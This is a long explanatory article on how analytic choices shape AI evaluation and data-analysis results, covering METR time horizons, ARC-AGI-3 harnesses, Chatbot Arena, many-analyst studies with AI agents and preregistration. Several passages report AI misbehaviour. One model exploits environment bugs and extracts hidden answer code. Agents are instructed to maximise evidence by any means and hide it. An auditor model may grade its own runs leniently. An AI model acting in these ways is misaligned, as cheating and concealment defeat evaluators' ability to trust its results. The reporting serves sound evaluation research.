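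All the 50% horizons in the table lie within METR's confidence interval, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping task families, tasks and attempts, so they show how much the result might change with another sample of similar tasks. They often extend a factor of two in either direction, so the note describes the selection of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. However, the intervals don't include uncertainty about the curve or the human times, and all the alternatives in the table are lower than the published 50% horizon.

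Other reasonable choices would raise the values. Using the arithmetic mean of successful human times instead of the geometric mean would increase the averages by about 25%. METR also ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28–47%.

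ErnestScribbler's estimate of the rate of progress varied much less, with the horizon's doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variant. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length could still change the trend. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for the easy ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

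The estimated doubling time is robust to how analysts treat the human completion times, but more sensitive to which tasks they include. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR wrote that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution, and it accepted that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

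Even a constant doubling time may not mean constant progress in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

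Differences between task populations can be larger than any of these. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that coding agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it was still only 35%. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on these tasks would have succeeded on more than half of the tasks in each group.

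Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them badly overstate what AI can do in real research. This is a fair criticism of readers who treat METR's number as a horizon for all research work, but less fair as a criticism of the number itself, since METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that horizons differ greatly between domains. OpenAI's tasks also have different time estimates and standards of success from METR's, so both sets of figures can be right.

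*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. The update also widens METR's population of tasks by adding longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

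### Three ways to count a cheat

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on a scoring rule far more than Opus 4.6's had depended on the choice of curve (METR, 2026, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*). METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

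| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Cheating is an intercurrent event, like a patient starting a second drug during a trial, and the three rows show three ways of handling it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeding honestly in three, failing honestly in four and cheating in three. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30%, dropping them gives 43%, and counting them as successes gives 60%.

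Counting cheats as failures is a composite strategy. It measures how often the model solves the task by permitted means, which a company needs to know if it wants working software rather than just a passed test. Counting cheats as successes is closest to a treatment-policy strategy, which accepts the recorded outcome however it came about. It measures how often the model gets a passing score, which is weak evidence of its ability to do the work.

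Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated has the same drawback as dropping refusals. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, the remaining attempts overstate its ability. Here, discarding them also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which explains the very high upper limit.

A fourth estimand, perhaps the one most readers have in mind, is how the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. None of the three numbers measures this. Counting cheats as failures underestimates it if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks to estimate it.

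The confidence intervals don't reflect these differences, because each covers only the uncertainty that remains after a rule is chosen. The interval for the first rule ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates. METR's standard practice was already to count cheats as failures, so it did not choose the 11.3-hour estimate after seeing the three results. Even so, METR didn't regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

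METR also has to find the cheats to apply the rule. It flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. Under the standard rule, every missed cheat that passes the task raises the estimate, so a model that hides its cheating better would seem more capable. METR says the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

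The rule for scoring cheats also affects comparisons between models, because some cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that cheating rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Counting cheats as successes on such tasks would help Grok much more than Claude.

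### Two conditions for one benchmark

Two results can also differ because the model worked under different conditions, even when the statistical analysis is the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and submits its moves.

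ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
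|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were the best in each column. They come from different effort levels, but this selection makes little difference because the gap at maximum effort is still 36 percentage points. Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

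OpenAI had argued for such a change two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI considered this the better test because its products use the same settings. ARC Prize thinks that a shared, minimal interface compares developers more fairly, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it.

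Both arguments are reasonable because the harnesses correspond to different estimands. One is the performance of a model with a standard interface, and the other is the performance of a model together with its developer's tools for managing memory. In a drug trial, this would be a difference in the treatment. Re-analyzing the Standard runs could not show how Astra would have performed with the adapter.

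Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now plans to report both conditions and label them clearly.

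### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scores

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric used to score the tasks could have produced the jumps.

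Suppose an answer consists of five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others, so the whole answer is right with probability $q^5$. As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 12%, 33% and 77%. Per-token accuracy increases by the same amount at each step, but a plot of whole-answer accuracy seems to show the model's ability accelerating sharply.

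Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent emergent abilities depend on the choice of metric, using arithmetic tasks and models from the GPT-3 family. When they replaced exact accuracy with a count of the token changes needed to correct the answer, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, they also found that the small models were sometimes right, which a short test can easily miss. In the BIG-Bench collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

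Wei answered that exact accuracy is often what people care about. If the right answer to a sum is 38, a model that writes 37 is still wrong, even though 37 is closer than 2. Exact accuracy is the right estimand for someone who needs correct sums, and for that person the jump is real. But the jump isn't evidence that something changed suddenly inside the model, a stronger claim that many readers took from the original plots.

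The choice of metric explains many sudden gains in performance, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics, which give partial credit.

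A smooth metric doesn't always make the exact score predictable either. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues studied multiple-choice tests, where accuracy depends on how the probability of the right option compares with that of each wrong one. The probability of the right option can rise smoothly while that of a wrong option rises faster, so to predict accuracy, researchers also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

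### Choosing among models

Developers can also choose which model to report without changing the analysis. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn these votes into ratings. Some developers could test several variants privately before a release and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

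"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated a family of models with an average rating of 1,200 and found that testing ten variants and keeping the best raised the expected rating by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to Chatbot Arena. The copies received different ratings, and several other models ranked between them.

The operators objected that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck. They compared this to complaining that the best shooter in professional basketball makes a higher share of shots than the average player. They argued that a developer that builds ten variants and releases the best one has a better model, which deserves its high rating.

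The expected-maximum formula helps separate luck from real differences between the variants. On the Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a rating based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of ten equally good variants would gain about 10 points from luck, and the best of 27 about 13. If the variants' ratings follow a normal distribution, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the error from voting. Most of the simulated gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants, so the operators have the better argument on this point. Luck could still matter among closely ranked models, or with fewer votes.

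Even a real difference in ratings may not hold outside the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Developers can use such data to tune variants to voters' tastes. Choosing the highest-rated variant then favours models that please those voters, who may want different things from other users.

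New votes on the selected variant would remove the part of its rating that was due to luck, as fresh prompts do for a selected analysis. But the new rating would still be for the wrong model if the developer released a different one. In April 2025, Meta advertised the second-place rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version entered the leaderboard later and ranked 32nd.

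## Many analyses of one data set: human teams, AI agents and systematic re-analyses

Re-analysing a published result shows which other answers were possible, but not which analysis another researcher would have chosen. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give many teams the same data and question, and each team decides independently how to answer it, so differences between the answers come from the analysts' choices. Researchers have recently begun to run such studies with AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own code.

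### Red cards and immigration

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams used 21 combinations of control variables. Their estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 to one of 2.93, with a median of 1.31 (a ratio of 1 means no difference). Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and the other nine found no significant effect.

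The split of 20 to 9 probably exaggerates the disagreement, because two teams with almost the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The range can also be misleading, because it depends only on the two most extreme teams and would tend to widen if more teams took part.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, report a larger study in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the scans in the same way.

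Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data contained two measures of immigration (four, counting alternative sources) and six of support for policies on jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Immigration could reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, so two teams that chose different outcomes could both be right.

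In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis. That is a fair defence of the design, but it supports Engzell's reading of the results. The organisers gave the teams a hypothesis without an estimand, so the spread shows how much a hypothesis leaves open rather than how far the teams would have disagreed about a single quantity.

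### AI analysts with a fixed estimand

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave every analyst the same estimand. They ran agents based on four language models on three data sets.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| The red-card data | Referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
| A randomised trial by METR | AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer | Ratio of geometric mean completion times with and without AI, allowing for differences between developers |
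| American National Election Studies surveys | People who watch more TV news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely | Standardised regression coefficient for TV news as a predictor of the mismatch |

Each agent cleaned the data, chose a model, and reported an estimate, a confidence interval, a p-value and a verdict on the hypothesis. Another language model then audited each run's full transcript and excluded invalid analyses, such as those with invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

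The agents still reached sharply different conclusions. On the election surveys, even the estimates that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive. The agents used different control variables, regression methods and standard errors, and combined the survey years differently.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents five personas, which are instructions describing the analyst's attitude. One told the agent to be neutral, a sceptical one to consider the hypothesis implausible, and a third to be already convinced of it. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the defensible analysis that most supported the hypothesis. The fifth added orders to maximise the evidence by any means and to keep this out of the report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the fifth persona than with the sceptical one on the election surveys,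 and 66 points higher on the METR trial. Telling the agents just to believe or doubt the hypothesis made only a modest difference.

The auditor excluded 21–23% of runs by the first three personas, compared with 53% and 57% for the two that searched for support. Excluding these runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It excluded 18% of the runs by its own model and 26–48% of the runs by the others. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but it may also have graded its own work leniently.

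The fixed estimands were not fully defined. An "adjusted" difference in red cards is complete only once someone specifies what to adjust for. On the election surveys, the agents had to decide how to measure the mismatch between ideology and policy views, and which years to include. In the terms of the E9(R1) guidance, they were choosing the variable and the population, so some of them were probably estimating different quantities. The METR trial is a cleaner test because the developers' tasks were assigned at random, so control variables should matter less. Even there, the agents handled completion times of zero in different ways, which matters because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero.

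In a further experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the method that one human team had documented in the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. A detailed specification can evidently remove most of the spread in estimates that a one-line estimand allows, although the experiment covered only one team's analysis of one data set.

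### Peer review among 150 agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested whether AI agents agree after criticising each other's work. They used 150 agents running on Anthropic's Claude models. The data covered every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024 for a large fund that tracks the American stock market, and the agents estimated yearly trends in six features of the market. They first worked alone, then revised their analyses after written reviews from other AI agents, and revised them again after seeing the five top-rated reports.

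The table shows the first-stage results. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, and the last column gives the choice that explained the most variation between agents.

| Trend | Median, % a year | Interquartile range | Most influential choice (share of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values (17%) |
| Quoted spread, the gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values (88%) |
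| Realised spread, what dealers earn on a trade | 4.75 | 5.28 | Weighting of trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values (21%) |
| Price impact, how far a trade moves the price | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure (62%) |

The disagreement about volume comes almost entirely from a difference in estimand. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because investors may trade fewer shares while share prices rise. The disagreement about the realised spread is harder to explain, since no single choice accounted for more than 14% of the variation.

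Peer review barely changed the interquartile ranges, although 42% of the agents switched to another measure afterwards. Across all six trends, 28% of the revisions moved an estimate towards the median and 36% moved it away.

Showing agents the top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80–99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, and the volume results support this explanation. After reading the reports, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switches should have been toward that measure. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right. Gao and Xiao tried only one round of review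 with simple instructions, so a better review procedure might have more effect.

The agents also explored fewer methods than the people in the study that the experiment copied. In that study, 164 teams of finance researchers tested similar hypotheses, and 58% of the teams calculated relative changes from one period to the next. All 150 agents fitted a trend line instead. Gao and Xiao think the wording of their instructions may have been partly responsible.

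### Do beliefs drive the results?

The human studies give conflicting evidence about whether analysts find what they expect to find. According to Bertran and colleagues, analysts' stated beliefs were only weakly associated with their results in both the red-card and immigration studies. But in 2026, George Borjas and Nate Breznau re-examined the immigration teams and reported that researchers' views on immigration were related to their findings.

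Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used the same survey data to see whether agents behave similarly. Among the 42 human teams that stated a position, the average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, which is a difference of 2.8 percentage points in the estimated change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. Miao and colleagues gave each agent a paragraph describing one view or the other, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap.

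The agents didn't reproduce the size of the human gap. In z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error), the gap was 5.7 between the agents and 0.6 between the human teams. The small human gap also helps to reconcile the conflicting accounts, because two groups can differ on average even if beliefs explain little of the variation between individual teams, particularly if a few teams report extreme estimates. The labels are also imperfect, because Miao and colleagues classed a team as anti-immigration if it strongly believed the hypothesis, but a researcher can favour immigration and still expect it to weaken support for welfare.

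Because the agents logged every step, Miao and colleagues could see how the gap arose. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred as its main result. In the first round, the two personas got nearly identical results. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they picked a final model. In one example of Gelman and Loken's forking paths, an agent of each persona saw essentially the same negative result from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to control for them.

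Some of the gap is unrelated to immigration. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that no real link remained, the personas still differed by 0.008. They also found gaps between opposing personas on three other questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects weight. When they fixed the measure of immigration and the outcome in advance, a similar gap remained. Fixing the estimand therefore doesn't stop an analyst from searching among samples, controls and models.

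However, these agents had unusual instructions, which repeated their perspective before every round, required a hundred models, and stated that control variables can change the sign of a result. This may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues, whose agents had no quota of models. The experiment shows that strong beliefs combined with long searches can produce opposite conclusions, but not how often human researchers search this way.

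Miao and colleagues also asked whether reviewers could spot the problem. After a separate agent had repaired any faulty statistical tests, another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reviewed the 160 final analyses from all four questions and passed 137 (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen statistical model, so they couldn't have known about the other 99 models.

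The human reviews are useful evidence that many of the analyses were defensible, but they don't show that AI can tell good analyses from bad ones. The AI and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 (70%). If the AI passed 86% of these analyses and the human majority passed 78%, they would agree about 70% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Miao and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, using a statistic designed for cases where most verdicts are the same.

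### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

A p-value compares a result with those that the same analysis would give on other data. Miao and colleagues propose an m-value (for "multiverse"), which compares a result with those that other analyses would give on the same data. Let $T$ be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a specified collection of acceptable analyses, and $t_0$ the reported result. Then

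$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{P(T \leq t_0),\; P(T \geq t_0)\}$$

A result in the middle of the collection has an m-value close to 1, and a result at either edge has one close to 0. To estimate it, Miao and colleagues use a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one. For the immigration question, twenty agents worked under each of three personas.
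2. The agents log every model they fit, including those they would never have reported. This produced more than 6,000 analyses.
3. An AI reviewer removes analyses with serious errors, which left 4,392.
4. The researchers find the share of the remaining analyses that are at least as high as the reported result and the share that are at least as low. They double the smaller share.

One anti-immigration team had reported a z-statistic of −12.2. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a z-statistic that low or lower, so the team's result had an m-value of 0.03. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, which includes significant effects in both directions. All the agents' analyses together cost about $100.

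Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been random draws from the agents' collection. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses and 16.7% among the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

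A less worrying explanation is that human results may lie at the edges of the agents' collection because people use methods that agents don't. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried, and a popular human method was missing from the agents' analyses in the finance experiment. The 897 results are also weaker evidence than 897 independent results would be, because each team contributed about 21 on average and results from one team are likely to resemble each other.

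An m-value also depends on which agents the result is compared with. In the finance experiment, a reported rise in trading volume of 5.8% a year would be close to the median of the 150 Claude agents, with an m-value of at least 0.8. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents from OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them counted shares instead of dollars. Only the remaining agent seems to have found a rise that large, so the same result would have an m-value of about 0.06.

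Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that researchers must report the agents, personas and prompts they used. When they rebuilt the immigration collection with Codex, the human results ranked in nearly the same order by m-value (correlation 0.93). This is reassuring for this data set, but the rebuild tests the choice of model more than the choice of personas and prompts.

Even a stable m-value measures how unusual an analysis is, not how good it is. If most agents overlook a confounder and one researcher controls for it, her result may be both the outlier and the correct one. The collection of analyses can also mix estimands. In the immigration data, the most influential choice was whether to measure the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving. Analyses of the number living there mostly gave negative results, while analyses of arrivals favoured positive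 ones. These are different questions about immigration, so Engzell's objection applies here too.

### Running every combination

Researchers can also run a multiverse analysis, listing the options for each decision themselves. Cassee and Feldt (2025) did this in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* for an earlier study that Cassee co-authored. The earlier study compared 685 software projects before and after they adopted continuous integration, which automatically tests each change to the code. Its conclusion was that after adoption, developers discussed changes less during code review but made about as many changes.

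Cassee and Feldt varied nine decisions, including the length of the time periods, how to average the data and how to fit the model. Only six of the 3,072 variants (0.2%) matched the original results on all four outcomes. About a third failed to confirm at least one claim, another third contradicted at least one, and in the rest at least one model couldn't be fitted.

The 0.2% makes the study look more fragile than it probably is, because a variant matched only if all twelve results, three coefficients in each of four models, had the same sign and significance as in the original. If each result matched 60% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would match in only 0.2% of variants. Cassee and Feldt also counted a variant as contradicting the original if it found a significant effect where the original had found none. For each of the two outcomes that measured discussion, about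 20% of variants matched the original and few contradicted it.

Some of the variants also estimated a different quantity. The original study followed projects for about a year on each side of the change, whereas the shortest variant, with twelve periods of seven days, covered six weeks on each side. A gradual decline in discussion might not be visible in six weeks. The length of the periods was the most influential decision, and changing it alone altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of comparisons. Rounding the data differently, which can't plausibly change the estimand, still altered the outcome in 2%.

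All six matching variants used 45-day periods, but the original study used 30-day periods. A rerun with the original settings should have matched, so something besides the nine decisions may have differed between the two analyses.

Other conclusions depend much less on the analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed several studies in computational social science. One had found that news outlets write more about China if their country trades more with it. Linde and colleagues ran 144 variants of that analysis, and every estimate they obtained was positive. About two-thirds were larger than the original. Some models never finished running, a failure that researchers rarely report.

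Another of these studies examined friendships in primary-school classrooms and made two claims. The first was that helpful children have more friends. The 95% confidence interval for this effect included zero in only 5 of 324 variants of the analysis. The second was that children tend to befriend others who are about as helpful as themselves. For this effect, the interval included zero in 277 variants. The original analysis used the 12 of 34 classrooms for which the model worked, and some variants could use only three. Many of the 277 variants may therefore have had too little data to detect the effect.

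Gao and Xiao automated the whole process for ten papers from a management journal. One agent lists the options for each decision, a second rates their validity, a third runs the combinations and a fourth checks the code. The agents first reproduced every paper's original estimates, then ran 1,755 variants at a median cost of $56 per paper. For most papers, most variants had the same sign as the published result, but far fewer were also significant. In one paper, all 216 variants had the same sign, but only 30% were significant. In another, the conclusion held in 58% of the variants that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

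These percentages depend heavily on the agent that rates the options. For three papers, it rated the authors' own main choice invalid, so a paper can score low because the agent rejected its method rather than because equally good analyses gave different answers. Gao and Xiao warn readers not to treat the scores as verdicts, and they withhold the papers' names to protect the authors. Withholding the names also prevents specialists in those fields from checking whether the agents' alternatives were reasonable.

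## Preregistration in studies of AI models: templates, trials and objections

When Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents only a one-line estimand, the agents' estimates varied widely, but clustered once the agents had a documented method. A preregistration therefore needs enough detail for someone else to run the study and get nearly the same number. One sentence was enough to identify 0.74 in the worked calculation because the example had already specified the model, the activation and the prompts. In a real study, the researcher has to specify those too.

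### A complete estimand for a patching study

Suppose pilot work suggests that GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, looks up a landmark's location in one particular MLP. Before testing this on new prompts, the researcher could register the following estimand:

> The model is GPT-2 small, in the attached checkpoint. The population is every ordered pair of landmarks from the attached list of 300 that stand in different cities and have names with the same number of tokens. Every city on the list is a single token. The clean prompt is "The [first landmark] is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The [second landmark] is in". The population includes only pairs for which the model gives the right city the higher logit in both runs. The intervention copies the output of the MLP in layer 6 (counting from 0), at the last token of the landmark's name, from the clean run into the corrupted run. The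 readout is the logit of the first landmark's city minus the logit of the second landmark's city, at the end of the prompt. The estimand is the mean increase in this readout from the corrupted run to the patched run, divided by its mean increase from the corrupted run to the clean run.

Even "counting from 0" matters, because layer 6 is the seventh layer in most software but the sixth in ordinary speech. She still has to decide how to estimate the estimand and what to conclude from the result, and the table shows how she could do so.

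| Item | Registered choice | Freedom it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 pairs, drawn with a stated random seed | Adding prompts until the result looks clear |
| Exclusions | Only the rule in the estimand, applied before any patching | Dropping awkward pairs afterwards |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval from resampling landmarks, because each one appears in several pairs | Choosing the narrowest interval |
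| Primary outcome | The share defined above; other layers and readouts are secondary | Promoting whichever result looks best |
| Decision rule | "Restores more than half" if the whole interval is above 50%, "restores less than half" if it is all below, otherwise "unresolved" | Deciding later what counts as success |
| Fallback | If the mean denominator is less than five standard errors from zero, report the mean increase in logits and claim no share | Improvising when the plan fails |
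| Pilot history | The layers, positions and prompts already tried | Presenting a search as a first attempt |

A preregistration needs further entries if researchers access the model through a company's servers. Vaccaro recommends registering the model's exact version, the access date, the sampling settings, the token limit and the rule for retrying failed calls. The date is necessary because a company can change a model without changing its name. If a second model grades the answers, the plan should also include that model's version and prompt.

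### Three templates

Published templates cover most of these items for other kinds of study. The earliest of the three compared here, in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023), is for researchers who train a model to predict an outcome and then test it on held-out data. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) covers evaluations of AI systems, from planning to the final report. Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants.

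| | Hofman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Vaccaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of registration | Once before training and again before testing | After the team has set its goals, design and project plan | Before data collection, in stages if necessary |
| Pilot work | Training and validation fall between the two records | Pilots follow registration, and the team documents any changes | Pilots come first, and the researcher discloses what she tried |
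| Changes to the plan | Listed in the second record, before the test | Explained in a final report filed with the plan | Disclosed and justified |

Hofman and colleagues want the first record to come before training because a researcher can choose a prediction problem that makes the model look good without using the test data. They describe an earlier study of how often people reshare posts on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reshares was almost 100% accurate. Few posts get that many, so a model can be very accurate by nearly always predicting "no". When the task was to predict the number of reshares from the same data, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who saw both results during validation might publish only the first.

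On their first form, the researcher therefore commits to the research question, the outcome, the predictors, the training and test data, the metric and the baselines. On the second, she records the finished model and its settings, and states whether she has already looked at the test data. She can still change the plan between the two forms, but readers will see that she did.

Vaccaro's staged option is useful when a researcher needs a pilot to set the difficulty of the task. Before running the pilot, she could register that she will add 500 tokens of context if accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%.

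Hofman and colleagues' forms cover the metric and the test data, but have no separate field for the population that the test data should represent. Carro and colleagues organise their protocol around the "estimator", their general term for an evaluation's main result. A team using either template should add a sentence defining the estimand. Researchers who patch or ablate a network also need to add the intervention, the layer and the token position, because neither template was designed for studying a network's internals.

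### What six students nearly did

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their forms in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Beforehand, they received training data in which the researchers had shuffled the outcomes, so they could examine each variable but not how the predictors related to the outcomes.

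Several students treated the first form as a list of options rather than a commitment, and the researchers had to remind them to choose. Hofman and colleagues thought that several would probably have tried both classification and regression without the form, then chosen between them based on the results. One student registered a plan to fill in missing data with the mean, later decided that the mode would be better, but kept to the mean because of the form.

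At the end, the researchers asked what the students would do if accuracy on the test data was lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described changing the model, for example by shrinking the network or trying other combinations of predictors, and then going back to the test data. An accuracy figure obtained that way is biased upwards unless the researcher reports every attempt. Two of these three students had said preregistration was beneficial.

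These statements came from six people considering a hypothetical situation, with no comparison group, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The researchers also stepped in when an entry was vague, which an online registry would not do. But half of the students planned to reuse the test data, only minutes after filling in a form meant to prevent it, so some researchers evidently need training as well as a form.

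### What a date stamp can prove

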